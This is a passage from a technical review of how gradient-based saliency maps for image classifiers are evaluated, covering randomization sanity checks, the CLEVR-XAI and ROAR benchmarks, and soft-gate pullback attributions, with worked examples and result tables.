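The gradient of a deep ReLU network resembles noise, so some of its good result on the test may come from this effect. The gradient differs from the method in this example because its fluctuations are part of the function the network computes. But the test cannot distinguish the two cases, so a low similarity is not evidence that the gradient explains a decision well.

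Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the covering test's blurred patches produce implausible images and that covering regions in other ways would give different results. The ROAR test, which retrains networks after removing pixels, gives guided backpropagation less support. *When Explanations Lie* cites results by Hooker and colleagues in which guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than random scores.

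Both findings about guided backpropagation can be correct. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and covering its distinctive edges will usually lower the score of the right class. A map can highlight those edges without depending on the layers that distinguish one class from another.

### When a map should stay the same

Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomizing the top layers preserves much of the network's behaviour, because the lower layers still extract the same features. If those features do not respond to a pixel, nothing built on them can either, so a good map should score that pixel near zero both before and after randomization. They saw this in VGG-16 when they randomized everything above layer 12. In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish remained visible.

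Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives two groups of positive activations, and every activation in the first group is at least K times as large as every activation in the second. With random Gaussian weights, the first group will usually contribute more. If its total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group contributes at least as much is no more than

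1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(K / √r),

where r is the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. If K is 5 and the groups are equal in size, the probability is about 6%. With ten times as many small activations as large ones, it rises to about 18%. The proof covers only one unit, but Binder and colleagues observed the same tendency in whole networks.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer near the top of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits were still clearly correlated with their original values, since the signal could go around the random layer. The relevance map barely changed, because most of the relevance came through the skip connection. A method that gave a completely different map here would have misrepresented a network whose output was much the same.

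These arguments limit how much a good map should change, though the limit is hard to calculate for a real network. Even so, a good map should not stay identical when the logits change completely. Randomizing the output layer of VGG-16 leaves the features intact but gives every class new weights, including new signs, and an explanation of the class score has to reflect those weights.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, but want researchers to use it only to detect whether randomization has an effect, not to choose between methods that pass. They also suggest scoring only the pixels to which the network responds, or removing the skip connection's contribution before comparing maps, though they admit that such corrections would have to be tailored to each architecture. In the version published in 2023, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they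 criticize the test more mildly and warn against treating it as a primary criterion.

### The task as a cause of similar maps

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images themselves can make the maps from a trained network and a randomized one look similar. An MNIST image, for example, contains a digit on an empty background. The trained network's map should highlight the digit, but the randomized network's map may do so too, because there is nothing else to highlight. The two maps can then match even if the method depends on the weights.

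They call this confounding because the task determines both the test images and what the trained network learns. To separate these influences, they compare trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones where a correct map should look different from a random network's map.

In one experiment, a network was trained to detect whether the bottom half of an MNIST image had been deleted, which was true of half the images. In another, each digit had a rectangle, a circle or nothing added to it. One network was trained to name the added shape and another to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The third experiment placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph determined the label, and the network predicted it correctly about 77% of the time.

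Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in all three experiments. On the paired photographs, the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network and from a network not trained on the pairs covered both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. They illustrate this with example maps and do not measure how often it holds.

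This is good evidence against the claim that guided maps are independent of the network. But the experiments do not show that guided maps depend on the later layers, because the compared networks can also differ in their early layers. Training on a new task can change the filters, and the filters affect which parts of the image remain in a guided map. The results are therefore compatible with the failure that *When Explanations Lie* found after correcting the bug. A more direct test would keep the convolutional layers fixed, train one output layer for the digit and another for the shape, and compare their guided maps for the same image.

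Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the network it explains. They think the test is too weak to separate useful methods from useless ones, and they recommend judging methods on the task at hand.

### Revised tests and recent results

Hedström and colleagues propose two changes to the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and develop them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One of them, Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), reduces the effect of noise by averaging over several samples before comparing maps. In the earlier example of a fixed picture with added noise, averaging 50 independent samples would raise the correlation from 0.1 to about 0.85 and reveal the failure.

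Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are randomized, instead of comparing the two maps directly. It assumes that a method should give a more orderly map for a trained network than for a random one. Noise present in both maps therefore doesn't improve a method's score. Hedström and colleagues report that the two versions are more reliable than the original. But because Efficient MPRT randomizes every layer at once, it cannot identify a map that depends on the early layers but ignores the later ones.

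Another response is to change the maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the scores that a pixel receives for every class and removes those that are irrelevant to the chosen class. With this step, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the test. Using the other logits can make a map more specific to a class, but it does not change the backward pass, so passing the test does not prove that the underlying rule has stopped losing information. For example, the maps of the composite relevance rule on VGG-16 change under randomization, but the details within each area still converge.

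The original test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to the maps of HiT, a new attention-based image classifier. After randomization, the maps had low similarity to the originals, but rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary correlation when only the classification layer was randomized. The choice of similarity measure therefore still affects how sensitive a method appears to be to that layer.

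*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test in 2026 and again found methods whose maps keep their structure in a fully random network. On VGG-16, maps from a stabilised version of the basic relevance rule had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals, and their edge directions had a correlation of 0.457. The basic rule is close to gradient times input, so some of this similarity probably comes from the input image.

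For individual images, the change in the backward paths was almost unrelated to the change in the map, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19 in absolute value. A map that stays the same after randomization still fails the test, even if the paths change a lot, because a user sees only the scores at the pixels.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

Passing the test shows that the map depends on the weights, which is a very weak requirement. A method that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and displayed the resulting noise would get a nearly perfect result without explaining anything, because any change in the weights would give an unrelated map. The plain gradient is more informative than such noise because it is by definition the exact derivative of the logit, which is true whether or not it passes the test.

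A failure is more informative than a pass, as long as the randomization changed the output. If randomizing the top layer changes the logits but not the map, the map cannot explain what that layer does. In a classifier, that layer combines features into class scores, so the map cannot explain why one class scored higher than another.

A map that fails the test may still be useful for studying the layers that were not randomized. For example, a guided map of a trained VGG-16 partly reflects its early filters, even though it is nearly the same for every class. A map can be dismissed as independent of training only if it stays the same when every layer is random. Once the bug is corrected, the guided backpropagation map changes in that case.

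## Tests on images whose relevant pixels are known

Randomization tests show whether a map depends on the weights, but not whether it highlights the relevant pixels. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows which pixels are relevant, because a classifier may use the background as well as the object. In *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Osman, Arras and Samek (2020) avoided this problem with a benchmark of computer-generated scenes, which they later expanded and named CLEVR-XAI.

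### Scenes, questions and masks

The scenes come from the generator for CLEVR, a dataset for testing whether networks can answer questions about images. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The objects come in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

The generator builds each question as a small program. The program for this question filters the objects by size, colour and shape until only one is left, then looks up its material. Running it on the scene's description identifies the relevant object. To find that object's pixels, Osman and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for every object. The relevant object's pixels form the mask.

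The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions of this kind about 10,000 scenes. Another 100,000 questions involve comparing, counting or combining objects, and their masks can include several objects. The average mask for a simple question covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, or 2.6%.

The explained network is a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers process the image, and a separate part turns the question into a vector. The network combines this vector with every pair of positions in the image features, passes each combination through four fully connected layers, and adds up the results. Three more fully connected layers then choose among 28 possible answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the main comparison uses only these.

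### Relevance mass and relevance rank accuracy

Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum of all the scores in the image. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. It depends on the ranking of the scores, not their size.

Suppose an image has eight pixels and the mask covers three of them. The scores are 6, 3 and 1 inside the mask and 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0 outside it. The mass accuracy is 10/16, or 0.63. The three highest scores are 6, 4 and 3, and two of these are inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.67. If the 4 were 40 instead, the mass accuracy would fall to 10/52, or 0.19, but the rank accuracy would stay the same.

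Both measures need one non-negative score per pixel, but most methods give three, one for each colour channel. How the channels are pooled can change the result considerably. Squaring the scores before adding them gives more weight to the largest ones. In the example, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 0.63 to 46/66, or 0.70, without changing the rank accuracy.

The effect was larger in the first version of the benchmark. Pooling by the sum of squares instead of the sum of absolute values raised the mass accuracy of integrated gradients from 0.38 to 0.68, and that of the positive-relevance rule from 0.53 to 0.80. Their rank accuracies rose by only 0.01. Rank accuracy is more sensitive to how negative values are handled. When Osman and colleagues summed the three channels and set negative totals to zero instead of taking their absolute value, the rank accuracy of integrated gradients fell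 from 0.47 to 0.34.

The main comparison used the pooling and settings that worked best for each method. These were chosen on the same simple questions used to score the methods, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. For the plain gradient's mass accuracy, the best version squared each derivative before pooling, and the pooling squared it again, giving fourth powers. Fourth powers would raise the mass accuracy in the eight-pixel example to 0.84. Rank accuracy is therefore the safer basis for comparing methods.

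### How the methods scored

The table gives average scores for the simple questions. The last column uses a mask of all the objects in the scene, so it measures how much of the map falls on objects rather than the background.

| Map | Mass, relevant object | Rank, relevant object | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-relevance rule, special input rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Positive-relevance rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
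| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The special input rule in the first row takes account of the range of possible pixel values.

This order is almost the reverse of that in tests of class sensitivity. The positive-relevance rule comes first here, although in deep networks it converges to one pattern for every class. The basic relevance rule did not converge in the class-sensitivity tests, but Osman and colleagues found that it performed very poorly here when they used it in every layer. Using it only in the last three layers, which should preserve more information about the answer, gave the same or slightly worse results.

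The gradient's disadvantage depends on the size of the object. When the mask had more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient's mass accuracy rose to 0.82, above guided backpropagation's 0.76, although guided backpropagation still had the higher rank accuracy, 0.63 to 0.55. Object size also partly explains Grad-CAM's low scores. The last convolutional layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so each corresponds to more than 300 pixels of the image, while the small objects cover 189 pixels on average.

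### Changing the rule in some layers or all of them

Osman and colleagues tried two versions each of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. One changed the ReLU rule only in the convolutional layers and used ordinary backpropagation in the fully connected layers. The other changed it throughout the network.

DeconvNet's accuracy was near zero when its backward rule was applied throughout the network, and about 0.15 higher when the rule was applied only in the convolutional layers. This is probably because the rule omits the forward mask. The network has no pooling layers, so applying the rule throughout would give the same map for every scene and every question with the same answer. Ordinary backpropagation in the fully connected layers restores their forward masks, which depend on both the scene and the question.

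Guided backpropagation gained about 0.10 from applying its rule throughout the network. Both versions use every forward mask, so the gain must come from discarding negative signals in the fully connected layers. These layers combine the image with the question to produce an answer, so discarding signals there could remove information about what made one answer score higher than another, even though it helps locate the object.

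### Locating an object and explaining a class

When a photograph has one main object, an attribution map can score well on localization just by tracing that object's edges, whichever class the user chooses to explain.

CLEVR-XAI is a harder test because each scene has several objects with similar edges, and the question determines which one is relevant. If a method's maps did not depend on the question, and the questions were about all n objects equally often, its average mass accuracy could be at most 1/n, because the masks do not overlap. Over scenes with 3 to 10 objects, this limit averages about 0.18. DeconvNet scores no higher than this, but guided backpropagation reaches 0.58, so its maps, unlike an edge detector's, must depend on the question.

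A method therefore cannot score well on these questions by highlighting every salient object. The questions do not test class sensitivity, however, because changing the question changes the network's forward pass as well as the relevant object. Suppose the question "What colour is the sphere?" switches off all the units that respond to other objects. The remaining active paths from every answer then lead back to the sphere. The maps for "red" and "blue" could be identical, and both would receive a perfect score because the sphere's pixels are relevant to either answer.

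A direct test would compare the maps for two answers to the same question about the same scene. Khakzar and colleagues found that masked maps for photographs hardly changed between classes, which is compatible with good scores on CLEVR-XAI. The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* likewise describes guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps as relatively high-resolution but not class-discriminative.

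Osman and colleagues argue that their results contradict the randomization tests. They could not confirm that convergence harms the maps in their 12-layer network, and they suspect that randomizing or retraining a network moves the test too far from the original prediction. This is a reasonable defence of masked maps as a way to find the object that a network used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes from the randomization results that guided maps cannot by themselves support strong claims about a model's reasoning. The benchmark supports the weaker claim that these maps can help identify where in the image the answer came from.

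In one of its mistakes, the network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball. Every map had a mass accuracy of zero for the ball, and Osman and colleagues concluded that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead. Such a map can show that the network used the wrong object, even if it cannot explain why "brown" scored higher than "yellow".

The masks leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise a shape. Resizing the image also makes each mask slightly larger than its object, so scores along the object's outline count as correct. To check whether the masks mark the relevant pixels, Osman and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object. The scores changed little: guided backpropagation's mass accuracy rose to 0.64, and the gradient's stayed at 0.49.

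### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test that Kim and colleagues later used for RectGrad. ROAR needs no masks of the relevant pixels, so it works on ordinary photographs. Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour in both the training and test images.

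Retraining is necessary because a network can misclassify images unlike those it was trained on, even when they contain enough information to be classified correctly. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph, the accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on the altered photographs still reached 63.53%.

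They trained five ResNet-50 networks for every combination of method, dataset and fraction removed. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, where lower is better.

| Pixels ranked by | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
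| Guided backpropagation, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 69.74% | 52.21% | 15.53% |

Hooker and colleagues write that guided backpropagation did worse than random scores at every fraction of pixels removed. Their detailed results show it doing slightly better than random at 10% on all three datasets, but far worse on ImageNet at higher fractions. It also did poorly in tests on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, and *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports similar results for RectGrad and guided backpropagation.

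### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the treatment of negative scores. ROAR ranks the signed scores, so removing the top 90% leaves the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels. For guided backpropagation, that tenth gave an accuracy of 70.38%. Hooker and colleagues also kept only the highest-scoring tenth and got 71.03%, while a random tenth gave about 63.6%. Both ends of the ranking are therefore more informative than a random selection.

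A likely reason is that a guided map often has positive scores on one side of an edge and negative scores on the other, since nothing rectifies the signal after the first layer's filters. Removing the positive side leaves the negative side, which still shows the edge. CLEVR-XAI's rank accuracy avoids this problem because it ranks the pixels of a guided map by their largest absolute value among the colour channels. When Hooker and colleagues squared the guided backpropagation scores before ranking them, the accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed fell by a further 8.4 percentage points, which made the squared maps slightly better than random scores.

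Redundancy also affects ROAR. Suppose a bird's beak and its feet each identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. A correct map highlights the beak, but a new network trained on images without the beak can learn to use the feet, so accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature has been removed. CLEVR-XAI uses the original network and unaltered images, so it avoids this problem.

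The retrained network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as a cue to the correct answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* notes. This could particularly disadvantage sharp maps. If a map traces the outline of a bird, replacing its highest-scoring pixels with a constant colour draws that outline on the image.

The last row of the ROAR table suggests that guided backpropagation does find useful regions. Squaring its maps and averaging them over 15 noisy copies of the image made it far better than random scores. On Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species, removing 90% of the pixels using these averaged maps reduced accuracy to 5.21%, compared with 38.12% for random scores and 12.40% when the same procedure used the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues observed that the averaged maps tended to remove whole objects, which leaves fewer redundant cues.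 A map therefore does well on ROAR if it covers everything that could identify an object, whereas it does well on CLEVR-XAI's rank accuracy if its highest scores fall anywhere on that object.

ROAR does not test class sensitivity directly either. A map that highlighted the whole bird, whichever species it was meant to explain, would still score well because removing those pixels would remove the evidence.

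### Recent benchmarks

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses relevance mass accuracy to evaluate attribution methods on brain scans, including guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Excitation Backprop. It takes the relevant regions from brain atlases and adjusts them to each person's anatomy. For some tasks it enlarges the masks by 2 mm, because the boundary of a region can provide information about its shape or volume. Scores just outside the boundary therefore count as correct, as in CLEVR-XAI.

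In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps distinguish a useful feature from one that merely stands out. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the photographs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

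The first network used the clue. Its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when it was tested on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. But maps from all three networks gave pixels in the watermarked area about twice the average score. For DeconvNet, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% of the variation in that area's relative score. Whether the watermark had been a clue or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2%. For an alpha-beta relevance rule, the figures were 54% and 3%.

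Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. DeconvNet and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark high scores, as did an edge filter. The basic relevance rule gave the watermark lower scores than it gave the same area without one, which suggests that its scores depended more on the size of the input values than on the edges.

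These results show that a bright watermark in a map is poor evidence that the network learned to associate the watermark with a class. The maps may still be right about what the networks responded to, because a network may detect a watermark in order to ignore it, and a watermark that covers part of an animal can change the output even if it is useless as a clue. Clark and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation, so it is unclear how much its forward masks would help to tell the networks apart.

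## Soft gates that keep negative signal

Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and RectGrad all produce cleaner maps by discarding negative signal, but this also makes the maps for different classes more alike. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń keep both positive and negative signal. In the backward pass only, they replace the forward mask's zeros and ones with soft gates, which can take any value between zero and one.

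Satkiewicz (2025) first proposed the method for convolutional ReLU networks in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*. The 2026 revision, written with Corizzo and Pietroń, extends it to networks with attention and other activation functions.

### Pullbacks and gradients

For any one input, the gates of a network have fixed values. If there are no biases, multiplying the weights and gates together gives one coefficient for each input feature. Satkiewicz and colleagues call this list of coefficients a pullback. In general, the gradient includes the effect of the input on the gates, while the pullback treats the gates as constants. For a ReLU network, the two are the same matrix product, because a small enough change in the input does not flip any gate. They also agree for max pooling, because such a change does not move the maximum.

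The pullback and the gradient differ for GELU, an activation function common in attention-based networks. GELU(z) equals z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. Φ(z) acts as a gate that opens gradually as z increases. The pullback multiplies the signal by Φ(z), while the gradient multiplies it by Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density.

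| Pre-activation z | GELU(z) | Pullback factor | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

At z = −1, the gradient reverses the sign of the signal because GELU decreases slightly until z reaches about −0.75, while the pullback keeps the sign. Since z times the pullback factor equals the unit's output, pullback times input still adds up to the logit in a GELU network without biases, but gradient times input does not.

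Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. The values (3, 1) have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so they become (1, −1). Any other pair in which the first value is larger gives the same result, so the gradient of the first output is (0, 0). The pullback treats the mean and standard deviation as constants, so it gives (1, 0).

In an attention layer, the output at each position is a weighted average of values from all positions. Both the values and the weights depend on the input. The gradient includes both dependencies, but the pullback holds the weights fixed and passes signal only through the values.

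### The soft gate as an expected mask

In a ReLU network, the pullback is just the gradient, so any improvement has to come from softening the gates. Suppose small changes in a unit's input make its pre-activation vary around z with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of τ. The unit is then active with probability Φ(z/τ), which is also the expected value of its forward mask. The soft gate uses this value in the backward pass:

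pass s × Φ(z/τ).

*Playing the Network Backward* derives a similar gate from a player who sees a noisy payoff. As τ approaches zero, the soft gate becomes the ordinary forward mask. If τ is very large, every gate is close to 1/2, and in a network without pooling, the map no longer depends on the image.

The table gives the gates of the example network at (2, 1) with τ = 1.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Forward mask | Soft gate |
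|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | 0.999 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.841 |
| h₃ | −1 | 0 | 0.159 |
| g₁ | 2 | 1 | 0.977 |
| g₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.841 |

For logit A, the gates at g change the signal (2, −1) to (1.95, −0.84). The h units then receive 1.95, −2.80 and 1.11, which their gates change to 1.95, −2.35 and 0.18. Input x₁ receives 1.95 − 2.35 − 0.18 = −0.58, and x₂ receives 1.95 + 2.35 + 0.18 = 4.48. The next table compares this map with those from the earlier rules and includes logit C, the sum of A and B.

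| Map | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−1, 5) | (3, −5) | (2, 0) |
| Soft gate | (−0.58, 4.48) | (1.72, −3.68) | (1.15, 0.80) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | (2, 0) |
| DeconvNet | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (−1, 3) |

The soft gate keeps the gradient's signs for both A and B, while guided backpropagation gives x₁ the wrong sign for A. The cosine between the soft maps for A and B is −0.95, almost the same as the gradient's −0.94. The gates depend only on the input, so the maps for A and B add up to the map for C, as the gradients do.

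The map for C shows a drawback of softening. Near (2, 1), x₂ has no effect on C, but the soft gate gives it a score of 0.80. About half of that score comes from h₃, which is inactive. DeconvNet makes the same kind of error on a larger scale.

Softening also breaks completeness. Multiplying the soft map for B by the input and adding the products gives −0.23, but the logit is 1.

Satkiewicz and colleagues soften max pooling in a similar way. Each position in a pooling region receives a share of the backward signal proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the position's value. They set τ = 0.3. If a region holds 1, 4, 0 and 3.9 and receives a backward value of 5, about 2.9 goes to the 4 and 2.1 to the 3.9, whereas ordinary backpropagation would send all of it to the 4.

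### The independence assumption

When soft gates are used throughout a network, the backward pass multiplies the expected masks along each path. This product equals the expected value of the product of the masks only if the gates vary independently, which Satkiewicz and colleagues assume.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, does not need this assumption. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.71 to both inputs gives the pre-activations at h a standard deviation of 1, the value assumed for the soft gates. The average gradient of A at (2, 1) then tends to (−0.68, 4.37). The soft gate gives a similar result, (−0.58, 4.48), with only one backward pass.

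Part of the difference comes from gates that depend on each other. The unit g₂ adds h₂ and h₃, and noise that switches off one of them switches on the other. So g₂ is always active, but its soft gate corresponds to being active only 84% of the time. The noise also affects g₁ more than a τ of 1 implies. In a deep network, many units share inputs, so the soft map is only a rough estimate of the averaged gradient.

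The 2025 version also proposed a more ambitious interpretation, the path stability hypothesis, which assumes that the pattern of active units largely settles during training. The network would then behave much like a kernel machine, a model that is linear in a set of features computed from the input, and the soft map would approximate that model's gradient. The main evidence was that the maps looked meaningful. The 2026 revision leaves a systematic test to future work.

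### Infidelity, Focus and Max Sensitivity

Satkiewicz and colleagues evaluated the method on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with three trained networks. Two of them, ResNet50 and VGG11, are convolutional ReLU networks. The third, PVT, is an attention-based network that uses GELU and layer normalization. They set τ to 0.6 for ReLU layers, so their gates were somewhat harder than those in the example.

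Their main measure was Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined as

Infidelity = average of (I · map − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²,

where f is the explained output and I is a random change subtracted from the input. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts it in its own terms, the measure treats the map as a prediction of how the score will change. Lower values are better.

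For example, setting x₁ to zero in the example network leaves logit A at 3, so the drop is 0. Setting x₂ to zero instead lowers A from 3 to −2, a drop of 5. The table shows what each map predicts.

| Map for A | Predicted drop, x₁ set to 0 | Predicted drop, x₂ set to 0 | Infidelity | Infidelity after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −2 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Soft gate | −1.15 | 4.48 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
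| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

The gradient's first prediction is wrong because setting x₁ to zero moves the input across the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient changes. The soft gate partly accounts for this. But the result depends on the size of the change. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest possible Infidelity for very small changes to one feature at a time. The evaluation used large changes, replacing square patches of the image with random values.

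The raw Infidelity score also depends on the scale of the map. Doubling the gradient map would raise its score from 2 to 20.5 without changing its pattern, so Satkiewicz and colleagues multiplied each map by the constant that gave it the best score. The gradient and the soft gate differ in more than scale.

Focus measures the share of an attribution map that falls on photographs of the target class in a mosaic, so higher values are better. A mosaic usually contains two photographs of that class and two of other classes, so a map that does not depend on the class would score about 0.5.

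Max Sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small changes to the input. The evaluation divided this change by the size of the original map, and lower values are better. In the example network, moving from (1.6, 1.5) to (1.5, 1.6) changes the gradient of A by 55% of its length, but changes the soft map by only 3% when τ is 1. The guided map changes by 100%, from (2, 2) to (0, 4), so masking negative signal does not remove these jumps.

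A stable map can still be a poor one, since Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that is the same for every input has the best possible sensitivity. They also show that moderate smoothing can improve both sensitivity and Infidelity, so good results on both could come from smoothing in general.

### How the soft gate scored

The table compares single maps from the gradient and the soft method. Random Logit compares the maps for two classes, and lower is better.

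| Network and map | Infidelity | Focus | Max Sensitivity | Random Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.952 | 0.032 |
| ResNet50, soft gate | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.119 | 0.062 |
| VGG11, gradient | 100.1 | 0.544 | 0.898 | 0.053 |
| VGG11, soft gate | 16.3 | 0.614 | 0.212 | 0.064 |
| PVT, gradient | 8.9 | 0.557 | 1.034 | 0.030 |
| PVT, pullback | 6.3 | 0.617 | 1.066 | 0.006 |

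The improvements on the two ReLU networks are large. Smoothing the input with SmoothGrad helped much less on ResNet50, giving an Infidelity of 66.9 and a Max Sensitivity of 0.639. SmoothGrad also took about 2.6 seconds for ten images, compared with 0.1 seconds for the soft gate.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also replaced the gradient with the soft method in SmoothGrad, in a version of SmoothGrad that adds noise to the weights as well, and in a procedure that changes the image step by step. Four pairs of methods, three networks and five measures gave 60 comparisons. The soft method was better in 46, including 33 of the 40 on the ReLU networks. It was worse in seven, and seven were inconclusive. The confidence intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

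The soft method improved Infidelity and Focus in all 24 comparisons and Max Sensitivity in 11 of 12. It improved the other two measures, which correlate the scores of groups of pixels with the effect of changing those pixels, in only 11 of 24. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that Infidelity suits images better, but all three kinds of measure are meant to test whether a map predicts the network's response or remains reliable, so the mixed correlation results weaken the case for the soft method.

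The results also depend on τ. On ResNet50, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.3 at the ReLU layers raised Infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5, while increasing it to 1 raised Infidelity only slightly, to 6.6. Making max pooling almost hard lowered Infidelity only slightly, to 5.8, but raised Max Sensitivity from 0.119 to 0.332. The soft ReLU gates therefore account for most of the improvement in Infidelity, while soft pooling adds stability. On VGG11, soft pooling made Infidelity worse, raising it from 9.1 with almost hard pooling to 16.3 with the default setting.

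### Class sensitivity

Random Logit is the random-logit test from *When Explanations Lie*, except that it compares the two maps by absolute correlation instead of SSIM. The soft gate did worse than the gradient on both ReLU networks, though all the averages are close to zero.

These averages are hard to interpret because they seem to include negative correlations that cancel positive ones. On ResNet50, the soft gate's score has a mean of 0.062 and a standard deviation of 0.42 across images, but numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.24. The standard deviations are more informative than the means. The gradient's is only 0.23, which suggests that the soft gate's maps for two classes are usually more strongly correlated, positively or negatively, than the gradient's. The difference is smaller on VGG11, where the standard deviation is 0.33 for the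 soft gate and 0.29 for the gradient.

The scores for the step-by-step procedure, PullbackAscent, give another reason for caution. The procedure adds the soft map to the image, recomputes the map for the changed image, and repeats this five times. The final map is the total change. With one step, this is the original soft map times a constant, so the Random Logit score should be the same. But the reported score on ResNet50 is 0.006 for one step and 0.062 for the soft map. The random choice of classes or another detail of the test apparently has a large effect on the average.

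With five steps, PullbackAscent had a lower Infidelity than the same procedure with the gradient (5.4 against 29.5) but a higher Random Logit score (0.212 against 0.002). Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that PullbackAscent reuses features shared by several classes and gradually reshapes them towards the chosen class. Their pictures show different structures for different classes, but they judged this by eye.

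The Focus score is better evidence that the soft maps depend on the class, because its test mosaics contain objects from other classes. A score of 0.746 on ResNet50 would be difficult to reach by highlighting every object equally.

### Missing comparisons

Satkiewicz and colleagues did not include guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad or the positive-relevance rule among their baselines. Their evaluation therefore shows that softening the forward mask can improve on the gradient, but not that it works better than discarding negative signal. A comparison on Focus would be particularly useful, since the masked methods gave nearly the same map for every class in earlier tests.

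The baselines included integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which had Infidelity scores of 66.8 and 73.2 on ResNet50. Captum's versions of these methods multiply by the input unless the user turns this off. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing maps that are multiplied by the input separately from maps like the gradient, so these two scores may understate how well the methods work.

The evaluation also has no parameter randomization test. In the example network, replacing the output weights (2, −1) with (3, 2) changes the soft map for A to (1.14, 4.71), which has a cosine of 0.93 with the original. The cosine was 0.79 for the gradient and 1.00 for guided backpropagation, so the soft map changes, but less than the gradient does. We can't tell from one small network how soft gates would behave on ResNet50, where they might also preserve image structure after randomization.

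No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The code is public and the method needs no retraining, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons on the same networks.

### Positive-only masks without ReLU

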